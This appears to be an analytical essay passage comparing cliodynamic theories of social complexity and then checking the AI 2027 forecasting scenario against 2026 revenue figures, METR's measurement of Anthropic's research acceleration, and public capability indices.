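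Researchers need dated changes and independent cases to tell rival causes apart. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review, lists eight quantitative studies of social complexity, six of which draw on Seshat. In one, published in 2022, Turchin's group tested rival causes by checking whether each predicted later changes. Farming and military technology, especially iron weapons and cavalry, predicted them best. Such predictions are better evidence of cause than any principal component, but societies across Eurasia copied iron weapons and cavalry from one another, so Galton's question of whether the cases are independent applies again.

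### Graeber and Wengrow

The anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow rejected the ladder altogether in *The Dawn of Everything* (2021). They argued that for most of history people deliberately experimented with different political arrangements, and that neither farming nor cities forced them to accept rulers.

Some of their cases move between Service's categories within a single year. On the North American plains, the Cheyenne and Lakota appointed police for the great bison hunts who could whip offenders or destroy their property. When the hunt ended, people dispersed into small bands and the police lost their authority. Other cases concern cities. In Ukraine, people built settlements of a thousand or more houses around 4000 BC, and archaeologists have found no palaces or royal tombs there. At Teotihuacan in Mexico, the inhabitants stopped building great pyramids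 around AD 300 and put up good stone apartment compounds for most of the population.

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah objected that Graeber and Wengrow often read too much into thin evidence. A city without an obvious palace may still have had a ruler, and some archaeologists think that few people lived in the Ukrainian settlements all year round. The historian Walter Scheidel accepted much of their account of how early societies varied, but argued that they underrate the long-run effect of farming. By two thousand years ago, a handful of empires ruled a large share of humanity, and societies organised in other ways were declining.

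The two sides are partly answering different questions. A few well-documented exceptions are enough to refute a necessary sequence, and the seasonal police of the plains are a strong example. But Graeber and Wengrow chose their cases because they were exceptions, so we can't infer from them how common such departures were. Scheidel's trend can be real even if every society had other options, as long as states kept conquering or absorbing the societies that chose differently. That is a condition in Popper's sense, and it depends on how societies treat each other, so we couldn't discover it from the record of a single society.

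Seshat is a poor tool for settling the argument because it records each location only once a century. It leaves out polities that rose and fell between those dates, and it would show a people who changed their form of government twice a year as a single row.

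## AI 2027 and its single leading company

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) describe month by month how AI might come to outperform people at every task. Most of the story takes place at OpenBrain, a fictional American company. By March 2027 OpenBrain has an AI that codes better than its best engineers, and over the rest of the year its systems overtake humans at everything else. When they published the scenario in April 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues thought 2027 was the most likely year for this to happen, though their median forecasts were later. They thought progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times faster or slower than in the scenario.

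AI 2027 uses a fictional company, OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real one, but OpenBrain closely resembles OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, used to work at OpenAI. The scenario's chart of training compute goes from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4 to OpenBrain's Agent-1, which uses 200 times as much compute as GPT-4.

OpenBrain's rivals are three to nine months behind it, and DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is about six months behind. These lags are realistic, since DeepSeek, xAI and Meta were all about six months behind in August 2026. The scenario is less realistic in that nobody overtakes OpenBrain. Competitors match its older public model in early 2026, but it soon pulls away again, whereas the real lead on Epoch AI's index changed hands five times in under two years. The other American companies stay in the background, though a LessWrong post, *se gyges response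 to ai 2027*, overstates this by complaining that the story erases every competitor except OpenAI.

### What the lead does in the story

In AI 2027's scenario, OpenBrain controls $200 billion of the world's $1 trillion of active AI compute in 2026. China has about 12% of the total, and a group led by DeepCent uses almost half of that, so OpenBrain has more than three times as much as its main foreign rival. This lets it run 200,000 copies of its coding system, Agent-3, which AI 2027 equates to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed.

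If four companies split OpenBrain's compute equally, each could run only 50,000 copies. Each might still get more than a quarter of the benefit, because the scenario assumes steep diminishing returns, with OpenBrain's enormous workforce only quadrupling the speed of its algorithmic progress. But the four would repeat many of each other's experiments, and none would have much of a lead.

The story measures the feedback from AI to AI research with a multiplier, m. A company with a multiplier of 3 makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in three weeks without AI. Algorithms supply about half of all progress and growing compute supplies the rest, so if compute grows as before,

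overall pace = 0.5 + 0.5m

| Date in the story | Best model | Multiplier | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| By January 2027 | Latest Agent-1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | 2 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | 2.5 |

In March 2027, OpenBrain makes two and a half months of ordinary progress every month. A rival whose models are six months behind makes at most one and a half, so the gap grows by at least one month of ordinary progress every month. If both had equally good tools, both would speed up, and the same gap in capability would take less and less time to close.

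The gap widens only if OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself, which it does from January 2027. If it sold access to Agent-2, its rivals could use the model in their own research. Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in February, and DeepCent hurries to get it running to use in its own research. Secrecy would also mislead forecasters, because someone who looked only at released models would think that progress had slowed just as it was speeding up.

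Real companies have been less secretive so far. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model in November 2026. It released Mythos 5.2 only to vetted organisations, and Fable 5.2 without that restriction. That gives rivals some of the benefit of Anthropic's best work, although Anthropic may have better models that it hasn't released.

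### Does any real company fit?

FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025) argues that no real company looks much like OpenBrain. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, helped write the scenario's timelines forecast, and had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters predicted. It thought that the scenario depended on at least one leading lab devoting most of its resources to AI for internal use, and that commercial success might matter more to the labs than a race to AGI.

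In October 2025, FutureSearch reviewed the candidates for the single leading company. OpenAI had moved towards consumers, with a video app and shopping features. xAI and Meta were working on companion chatbots, and Meta was also working on advertising. FutureSearch considered Google too large, slow and regulated. Anthropic was concentrating on faster research through coding agents, but it was also the most safety-conscious lab and so the most likely to slow down. FutureSearch called all this light evidence for its slower forecast.

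"Light" is roughly accurate, because the scenario requires only one company to behave like OpenBrain. If three companies each had an independent 30% chance of behaving that way, there would be a 66% chance that at least one did. Companies also change their plans. In September 2026, OpenAI announced its "automated research intern", and its president said that most of the company's revenue already came from business customers, as reported in the Russian-language *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026).

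Anthropic now looks more like OpenBrain than it once did. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi reads the share prospectus to mean that Anthropic has made recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) the core of its business plan and warns that it will lose to rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Claude made over 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown that month, as FutureSearch might have expected, but Zvi concludes from the prospectus that the company won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

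Anthropic's finances still don't match OpenBrain's very well. OpenBrain earns $35 billion in 2026 and spends $40 billion on compute. Anthropic earned $33.2 billion in the first nine months alone, so it probably passed OpenBrain's full-year revenue in October. Its compute and infrastructure costs rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, from the same months of 2025, to about $18.8 billion. That is about 57 cents for every dollar of revenue, half OpenBrain's rate, and some of it went on serving customers. This supports FutureSearch's point about commerce, even though Anthropic is the company that fits OpenBrain best.

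Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that Kokotajlo runs, has dealt with the possibility of a slowdown by forecasting what will happen if companies go as fast as is technically feasible. A voluntary pause at Anthropic would no longer count against such a forecast, but readers who want to know what will actually happen have to estimate the chance of a pause themselves.

### Grading the pace

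The scenario's predictions are specific enough to check against events. In August 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated that AI was progressing at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. They calculated that a pace of 75% would lead to an automated coder in mid-2027, and Kokotajlo put the date at early 2028 if the pace was nearer 60%.

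Those dates imply that the milestone comes about 20 months into the story, since 20 months of progress would take 27 months at 75% of the scenario's pace and 33 months at 60%. (Their automated coder is slightly less demanding than the superhuman coder of March 2027.) The calculation assumes that real progress stays the same fraction of the scenario's pace, including through 2027, when the story speeds up because of feedback inside OpenBrain. A good grade for 2025 and 2026 is little evidence of how accurate the 2027 forecasts are, because most of the forecasts for the earlier years extrapolated straight lines.

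They list China among their misses. Its government hasn't merged the country's AI projects, as it starts to do in mid-2026 in the story. They thought "about six months behind" was basically right for the best Chinese models, which were about four months behind on the ECI. But they noted that a four-month lag would mean China already had a model as good as Claude Mythos Preview, which seemed false. Their biggest error was on public interest in AI, as measured by the survey they had chosen. The speed-up of research was further behind schedule than the other measures, partly because they had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping researchers when the story began.

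No single company leads on every measure on which OpenBrain leads. Anthropic has the highest revenue, OpenAI set most of the recent records on Epoch AI's index, and xAI has the largest data centre. Comparing OpenBrain with the best real figure for each measure would combine several companies and overstate how far any one of them had got. Those companies can't pool their chips, staff and secret models to speed up one another's research.

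The forecasters have changed their dates several times. In July 2025, after a critic found mistakes in their model, they moved its median for a superhuman coder a year and a half later. Lifland agreed that the number of parameters they had set by judgement was a reason to distrust the forecast. According to FutureSearch, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to 2029 by August 2025, and Lifland had given about 2032 in June. They moved their dates slightly earlier in August 2026 and earlier again in November, after METR's study of Anthropic.

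### Three ways to date an automated coder

The team's new model originally used only METR's time horizon to estimate how capable an AI would have to be before the leading company would rather do without its human engineers than without the AI. The forecasters disliked having to guess which time horizon would be long enough, and people disagreed about how sharply the trend would curve upwards. In August 2026 the forecasters therefore added two more anchors, or ways of tying the model to data.

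| Anchor | What it extrapolates | Who supplies the data |
|---|---|---|
| Coding uplift | How much faster engineers code with AI | Mainly Anthropic's staff surveys, with outside estimates |
| Time horizon | Length of task that the best model can complete | METR's tests, with most records from OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Revenue | Annualised revenue of the leading developer | OpenAI at first, then Anthropic |

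Coding uplift gets the most weight. If engineers work u times as fast with AI, the simple version of this method assumes that u − 1 doubles at regular intervals of d months. The wait is then

months = d × log<sub>2</sub>[(u<sub>AC</sub> − 1)/(u<sub>now</sub> − 1)]

where u<sub>AC</sub> is the uplift at which the automated coder arrives. Kokotajlo's central guesses are 2 for today's uplift, 20 for the automated coder and five months for each doubling. That makes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which leads to spring 2028.

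Anthropic's figures give a much earlier date. In its surveys, average uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so u − 1 doubled every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to three and a half months because Claude Mythos Preview had been above Anthropic's usual trend. With that doubling time and a starting uplift of 4, the wait is nine months. At the other extreme, METR had measured an uplift as low as 1.04 in a study of software developers, though it thought this estimate was biased downwards because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. With a starting uplift of 1.04 and a five-month doubling time, the wait is 44 months.

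Employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them. Todd thinks the true increase in productivity was closer to 1.6 than 4. If employees exaggerated u − 1 by a constant factor, the doubling time wouldn't change, but if they exaggerated more with each impressive new model, uplift would seem to rise faster than it really did. Checking for that requires comparable surveys from other companies.

Under the revenue anchor, revenue grows tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. The frontier is rising at about 15 points a year, so this implies tenfold growth a year. That matches Anthropic's record, but OpenAI's revenue has grown only about 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase would take 22 months, or about 28 ECI points.

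Tracking whichever company is in the lead creates a further problem. The series grew at OpenAI's rate until Anthropic overtook it in 2026, and at Anthropic's rate after that. Anthropic took the lead because it had been growing so fast, so extrapolating its past rate from then on is selection on the outcome. The forecasters partly corrected for this by expecting a slowdown and using central growth estimates of five to seven times a year.

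Kokotajlo was struck that all three anchors gave him basically the same date. He had chosen the parameters for each before working out the results, which is good practice, although the team admits to possible unconscious bias towards its existing views. But the anchors aren't independent evidence, because Anthropic supplied most of the recent data on the growth of both uplift and revenue, and several of the latest time-horizon records. An unusually good year at Anthropic would bring all three dates forward.

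### Adding two companies' revenue

Revenue also shows how a total can accelerate when no company does. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had a run rate of about $20 billion and Anthropic one of about $9 billion. (A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year.) Suppose that OpenAI's keeps growing 3.5 times a year and Anthropic's ten times:

| Run rate, $ billion | OpenAI | Anthropic | Total | Growth of total |
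|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 20 | 9 | 29 | |
| End of 2026 | 70 | 90 | 160 | 5.5 times |
| End of 2027, same rates | 245 | 900 | 1,145 | 7.2 times |
| End of 2027, Anthropic slows to 3.5 | 245 | 315 | 560 | 3.5 times |

The total's growth is the average of the two companies' growth, weighted by their revenue at the start of the year. Anthropic has 31% of the total at the start of the first year and 56% at the start of the second, so the average moves towards Anthropic's tenfold growth even though neither company has sped up. In continuous time, if each company grows at a constant rate, the total's growth rate increases at a rate equal to the revenue-weighted variance of the companies' growth rates.

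If Anthropic slows to OpenAI's rate after the first year, the acceleration disappears. In that case, someone who had extended the trend in the total, from 5.5 to something over 7, would forecast about twice the actual revenue at the end of 2027.

Todd found this kind of rise in the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini. That revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised 8-fold in early 2026. Projecting the two constant rates back from the end of 2025 gives 3.8-fold growth in 2024 and 4.4-fold in 2025, so the changing mix of companies could explain a good part of the increase through 2025.

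It doesn't explain the first quarter of 2026, when Anthropic's revenue tripled, which is 81-fold growth at an annualised rate. Todd doubted that this could last, because there wasn't enough compute. He left open whether Anthropic would return to growing tenfold a year or converge on OpenAI's rate once it had no more market share to take.

### What happened in 2026

Anthropic filed its share prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), in October 2026. The accounts confirm the earlier tenfold growth. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge* (2026) gives revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, which is 9.4-fold growth in 2024 and 11.9-fold growth in 2025.

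Anthropic's growth then slowed abruptly. Its revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $17 billion in the third. Sustained for a year, the second-quarter growth rate would multiply revenue by 36, and the third-quarter rate by 4.6. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). That nearly 50% quarterly increase is equivalent to growth of about five times a year. The two companies' growth rates had converged, at least for that quarter, but both were well above 3.5 times a year.

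They soon diverged again. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* reports that Anthropic's run rate rose from about $71 billion at the end of September to $81 billion a month later. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its projections.

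On the constant-growth paths, Anthropic's run rate would have been $61 billion at the end of October, which was a quarter too low, and OpenAI's would have been $63 billion at the end of November, which was a quarter too high. If Anthropic kept adding $10 billion a month and OpenAI stayed flat, their combined run rate would be about $151 billion at the end of 2026, or 5.2 times its starting level. The forecast of 5.5 times would then be nearly right for the two companies together because its errors for each had cancelled out.

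The companies' accounts aren't fully comparable, because Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners in full, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. This exaggerates Anthropic's size but not necessarily its growth. If all Anthropic's figures were a quarter lower, the total in the simple projection would grow 5.1 times in the first year instead of 5.5.

One quarter of data isn't enough to establish why Anthropic slowed. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) considers whether demand for Anthropic's products is close to saturation, while Zvi attributes the slowdown to a period when its models compared poorly with OpenAI's and expected growth to pick up. The October figures don't show a pickup yet. The rise from $71 billion to $81 billion in a month is equivalent to 4.9-fold growth in a year, about the same rate as in the third quarter.

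Competition also affected prices. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price reductions and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, its revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%. This is a weakness in the revenue anchor, because a company several months ahead of everyone else can charge much more for a better model than a company whose rivals are about as good. Revenue would probably follow capability more closely at OpenBrain than at Anthropic.

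Anthropic's compute contracts give a rough idea of the growth it is preparing for. It has committed to pay $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. In the first nine months of 2026, it earned $1.77 of revenue for each dollar it spent on these. At that ratio, the commitments would support revenue of about $125 billion. If revenue grew 3.5 times a year from a run rate of $71 billion, Anthropic would earn about $142 billion over those twelve months. If it grew tenfold, Anthropic would earn $278 billion. Anthropic can still buy more compute at short notice, but Nolan reports that it pays significantly more for this than it does under its long-term contracts.

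## Anthropic's measured acceleration compared with OpenAI, Google and the public frontier

In AI 2027, OpenBrain speeds up because its own models do more and more of its research. Over eleven weeks in 2026, METR investigated whether the same was happening at Anthropic and concluded that it probably was. Several forecasters moved their forecasts earlier. There is much less evidence on whether they should expect the same at OpenAI and Google.

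### What METR measured

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published their assessment on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of the data it saw, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, algorithmic efficiency and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed key staff about 15 times, but the interviews did not cover the most sensitive topics.

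The main result uses AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it. The LessWrong thread *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) gives the new trend as 29 points a year, which implies that the old one was about 15.

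Doubling the pace on the index far more than doubles the yearly growth in the time horizon. If five points still correspond to one doubling of the horizon, a gain of 15 points in a year multiplies it by 8, and a gain of 29 points multiplies it by about 56.

METR's overall judgement is less precise than the confidence interval. It thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German reprint of METR's summary, includes METR's reasons for finding any marked acceleration surprising. Research has diminishing returns and progress depends on compute, so other inputs would have had to grow remarkably fast. Most METR staff on the project now accept the twofold estimate, but they still disagree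 about parts of the evidence.

### How much came from AI?

METR is confident that training compute didn't cause the acceleration, because Anthropic's compute was growing no faster than before. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025, when the trend first became steeper.

The 80% is a share of the increase in Anthropic's pace, not of all its progress. Going from 1 to 1.9 is an increase of 0.9, and the fifth of that not due to AI is 0.18. Without AI, Anthropic would be moving at 1.18 times its old pace, so AI makes it 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6, times as fast as it would be otherwise. On METR's central figures, the effect of AI is therefore smaller than "twice as fast" suggests.

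Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes one argument for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. The argument is that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but couldn't explain why it has lasted. This isn't very convincing for breakthroughs. Reasoning models were one, and the frontier has kept up its faster pace for about two years since OpenAI introduced them.

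Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. They leave open how much of the acceleration came from AI. Spending and AI overlap as explanations because Anthropic spends some of that money on running AI agents for its researchers. Someone who counts the agents as an input will attribute their contribution to spending, while METR will attribute it to AI. To separate the two, researchers would need to estimate what the same money would have achieved if Anthropic had spent it on people or experiments.

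The Indian Express reports that in informal polls on Anthropic's chat system, users of the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and one person's productivity isn't the company's rate of progress. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey in May for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

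If Anthropic's researchers were 12 times as productive, the extra productivity would be speeding up progress surprisingly little. Suppose progress rises as a power of the work people get done. For 12 times the work to produce only 1.6 times the progress, the exponent has to be about 0.19, which means doubling everyone's output would speed up progress by only 14%. That could happen if researchers spend most of their time waiting for compute to run experiments, but it's at least as likely that they aren't 12 times as productive.

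Kwa (2026), a METR researcher who led the original time-horizon study, estimated productivity from code output rather than opinions. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that the new code was as good as the old and no wordier, and concluded that coding agents alone had made researchers more than twice as productive, though others at METR disagree.

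A simple formula shows how much depends on those assumptions:

research output = code<sup>a</sup> × other work<sup>1 − a</sup>

The importance of code is represented by a, and output grows with the amount of code raised to the power a if other work stays the same. If a is one half, eight times as much code produces 2.8 times as much output. If a is one third, output only doubles. If a is one third and half the new code is padding, useful code increases fourfold and output rises to 1.6 times its original level.

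### The baseline and the Mythos jump

METR's estimate of 1.9 depends on how it did the calculation. Bot Mutiny reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across other reasonable choices. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4.

METR has two possible explanations for the drop from 1.9 to 1.4. Anthropic's older models may have AECI scores that are too low, which would make progress before October 2025 look too slow and progress since then look too fast. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case 1.4 could understate how much Anthropic has accelerated. The first explanation fits METR's warning that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low. If the baseline were 21 points a year instead of 15, growth of 29 points a year would be an acceleration of 1.4.

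METR also lists reasons to expect errors in the other direction. Some growth rates had risen further just before the study ended, and AECI has sometimes underestimated the growth in a model's real-world impact. But AECI mostly covers tasks with answers a computer can check, which may exaggerate the improvement.

Part of the acceleration may have been a single jump. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in spring 2026, it estimated its earlier trend at about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a new, more capable model family, was 5.8 points above that trend, but Opus 4.7 was only one point above it. dprkay found that a jump at Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fits METR's data quite well.

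Suppose Anthropic spent six months on its old trend, jumped 5.8 points and then spent six months at 1.63 times the old rate. It would gain 6.8, 5.8 and 11.1 points, a total of 23.7, or 1.7 times its old annual gain. The next year, with no jump, it would gain 22.2. Forecasters who treated the whole increase as a faster rate would count the jump again every year. However, METR's data is evidence against a jump with no later acceleration, as dprkay accepts.

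### Anthropic's own account

Anthropic was less sure in private than in public that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of 2. In the public version of its August risk report, it said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the overall figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

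The exact number matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2, the point at which AI doubles the pace of progress. By then, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development more closely. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

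On 10 November, Anthropic said in a filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. In the document accompanying Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic had judged that the model didn't meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The filing is therefore partly a forecast, not a second measurement that confirms METR's.

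According to ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis within weeks of METR's. Anthropic's report would be most useful if it included the scores behind AECI, since METR's report gives outsiders little evidence to check.

Anthropic also publishes an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company put this share at under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August, and noted that its own models had made the ratings. Zvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly automates nearly all of it by the end of that year.

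Many different curves fit two data points. If the share was exactly 1% in February, a straight line from 1% to 26% reaches 90% around the end of 2027, while an S-curve through the same points reaches it in early 2027. Neither curve accounts for the possibility that the last tasks are much harder to automate than the first. The rating also doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done, because Claude could lead a project that takes just as long as before.

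### From Anthropic's pace to everybody's dates

Lifland and colleagues brought their date forward to 2027 mainly because of this study. Zvi says the result is several months ahead of the original AI 2027 scenario. That roughly matches the scenario's figures, in which OpenBrain's overall pace reaches twice the normal rate in January 2027. But if AI alone speeds up Anthropic's progress by only 1.6 times, the result is much closer to the scenario's schedule.

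Zvi writes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought after reading the report that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Zvi changed his own view only slightly, because he had already expected something like this.

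One company's acceleration changes the frontier only once that company takes the lead. Suppose Anthropic starts eight points behind its best rival and gains 29 points a year while the rival gains 14. For about six months, Anthropic's acceleration doesn't affect the frontier. Then Anthropic takes the lead, and the frontier starts rising about twice as fast. A forecaster who believes in the acceleration should therefore expect the public frontier to speed up once Anthropic has been ahead for a while.

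If AI help caused Anthropic's acceleration, OpenAI and Google should have sped up noticeably too, unless Anthropic's coding agents or its ways of using them are much better. Both companies have strong coding agents of their own.

### The public frontier hasn't doubled its pace

Epoch AI's index provides a rough test of the first of these predictions. Two models fix its scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Both were at the frontier when they were released, GPT-5 only two months before October 2025. By the start of August 2026, the best score was 162.5.

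| Period | Gain in best public score | Points per year |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 to August 2025 | 20 | about 18 |
| August 2025 to start of August 2026 | 12.5 | about 13 |

The fall from 18 to 13 probably isn't a real slowdown, because the first period includes the jump to reasoning models. From the first reasoning models to the summer of 2025, scores rose at 14.6 points a year. If the second period ends at the last record, in June 2026, its rate is 14 or 15 points a year. Neither comparison comes close to showing a doubling after October 2025.

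METR's public results also suggest that the public frontier is advancing more slowly than Anthropic. The record time horizon was still doubling every 3.6 months in November 2026, or 3.3 times a year. At five index points per doubling, that is a gain of about 17 points a year, much closer to the public frontier's pace than to Anthropic's 29. The title of the November update by Kinniment and colleagues describes the relevant capabilities as improving rapidly but getting harder to measure, so this conversion is only a rough check.

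The public frontier had sped up before, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), Epoch AI fitted several curves, including steady and accelerating ones, to four measures of progress and tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist thinks Anthropic may have had the same acceleration as OpenAI, only later. OpenAI's scores started rising about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's pace did not change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. Because each company sped up only once, the two doublings did not compound, and the frontier isn't moving at four times its original pace.

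On this account, METR measured Anthropic catching up with OpenAI in scaling up reinforcement learning for reasoning. Naam also thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration in public scores came from catching up with the frontier. A lab's gain is the frontier's gain plus any narrowing of the gap between them. If the frontier gained 21 points in a year and Anthropic went from eight points behind to level, Anthropic would gain 29.

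The catch-up account is plausible for late 2025, when METR also thinks causes other than AI were important. However, Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, about eight months before its trend changed. It may have needed that time to scale the method up, but nobody outside the company can check this. The account also fits 2026 less well if, as METR believes, AI's contribution kept growing. Catching up should produce a single period of faster progress that eventually levels off, while AI help should speed progress up further as the models improve.

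The timing of coding agents doesn't establish what caused the break either. *When AI builds itself* dates Anthropic's use of agents that can write whole files to 2025–2026, which is about the right time to have caused it. But OpenAI's engineers also had coding agents by then, and OpenAI's public scores show no matching second break.

### Could unreleased models hide it?

Outsiders can't see all of Anthropic's acceleration because METR's data includes three models the company hasn't released. The Indian Express gives their code names as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and says Anthropic finished training them between July and October. OpenAI or Google could have similar unreleased models, in which case public scores would underestimate their pace.

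A constant delay between training and release doesn't cause this problem, because the public trend has the same slope as the internal one, only later. The delay has to be getting longer:

public pace = internal pace × (1 − d)

where d is how many months the delay grows per month. To hide a doubling completely, d must be one half. After a year, the delay would be six months longer than at the start, and the internal models would be about 15 points ahead of where the old trend would have taken them.

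That is a large gap to hide, and the little evidence from Anthropic suggests much smaller gaps between unreleased and public models. dprkay points out that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates on METR's chart as two public models and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. At 29 points a year, that's about three weeks of progress. Infobae reports that Anthropic had estimated an acceleration of 1.7 in the document for its Haiku 5.5 model, and that METR's figure was higher because it added newer unreleased models. Most of the measured acceleration was therefore already present before METR added those models.

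Peter Wildeford, quoted by Zvi, goes too far when he says that the faster acceleration is visible only when internal models are included. Those models do help to rule out the possibility that Mythos was a one-off jump with no change in the underlying pace. But including them raises the estimate for Anthropic only from 1.7 to 1.9, whereas OpenAI's internal models would have to turn a nearly unchanged pace into a doubled one. OpenAI held o3 back for months, so its release delays could be growing, but this can't be assumed.

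### Real tasks at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's September 2026 post *Research acceleration* charted how often AI completed its researchers' actual tasks, for tasks of different lengths, each month from January to July. Google DeepMind released a similar chart for a single period with its Gemini 4 Argon model. In November, OpenAI published a longer series using a revised method.

Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward because vague or impossible requests, or faulty tools, may have caused some of the failures.

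These are far shorter than the horizons that benchmarks imply. When Naam converts the companies' index scores into time horizons, he gets about nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times its figure, and about six hours for Google, 41 times its figure. He thinks AI 2027 overestimated the length of real tasks by a factor of more than 100.

Much of the gap could come from how well the people used as the baseline know the project. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person who is new to the project, while OpenAI's staff judge their own work, which they know well. On METR's code, its contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its own staff. Dividing nine hours by those numbers gives roughly 30 to 105 minutes, which shrinks the unexplained gap from 33-fold to between two- and sevenfold. Naam accepts that METR expected a gap of up to tenfold and that the AI 2027 team had warned of one.

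He also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend or AI 2027 would predict. This is harder to explain by outsiders being slower than insiders. If outsiders always take ten times as long, the horizon is ten times too long, but its growth rate is still correct.

But researchers may be giving better models harder work. Suppose half of the 15-minute tasks are tidy, with a 90% success rate, and half are messy, with a 70% success rate, for an average of 80%. A new model succeeds on 95% of tidy tasks and 75% of messy ones, so researchers trust it with more messy tasks, which now make up three quarters of the total. The average is still 80%, so the measured horizon hasn't changed even though the model is better at both kinds of task. OpenAI could check for this by giving each new model the same set of old tasks. Until it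 does, the results are consistent with both this explanation and Naam's, which is that real progress is much slower than benchmarks imply.

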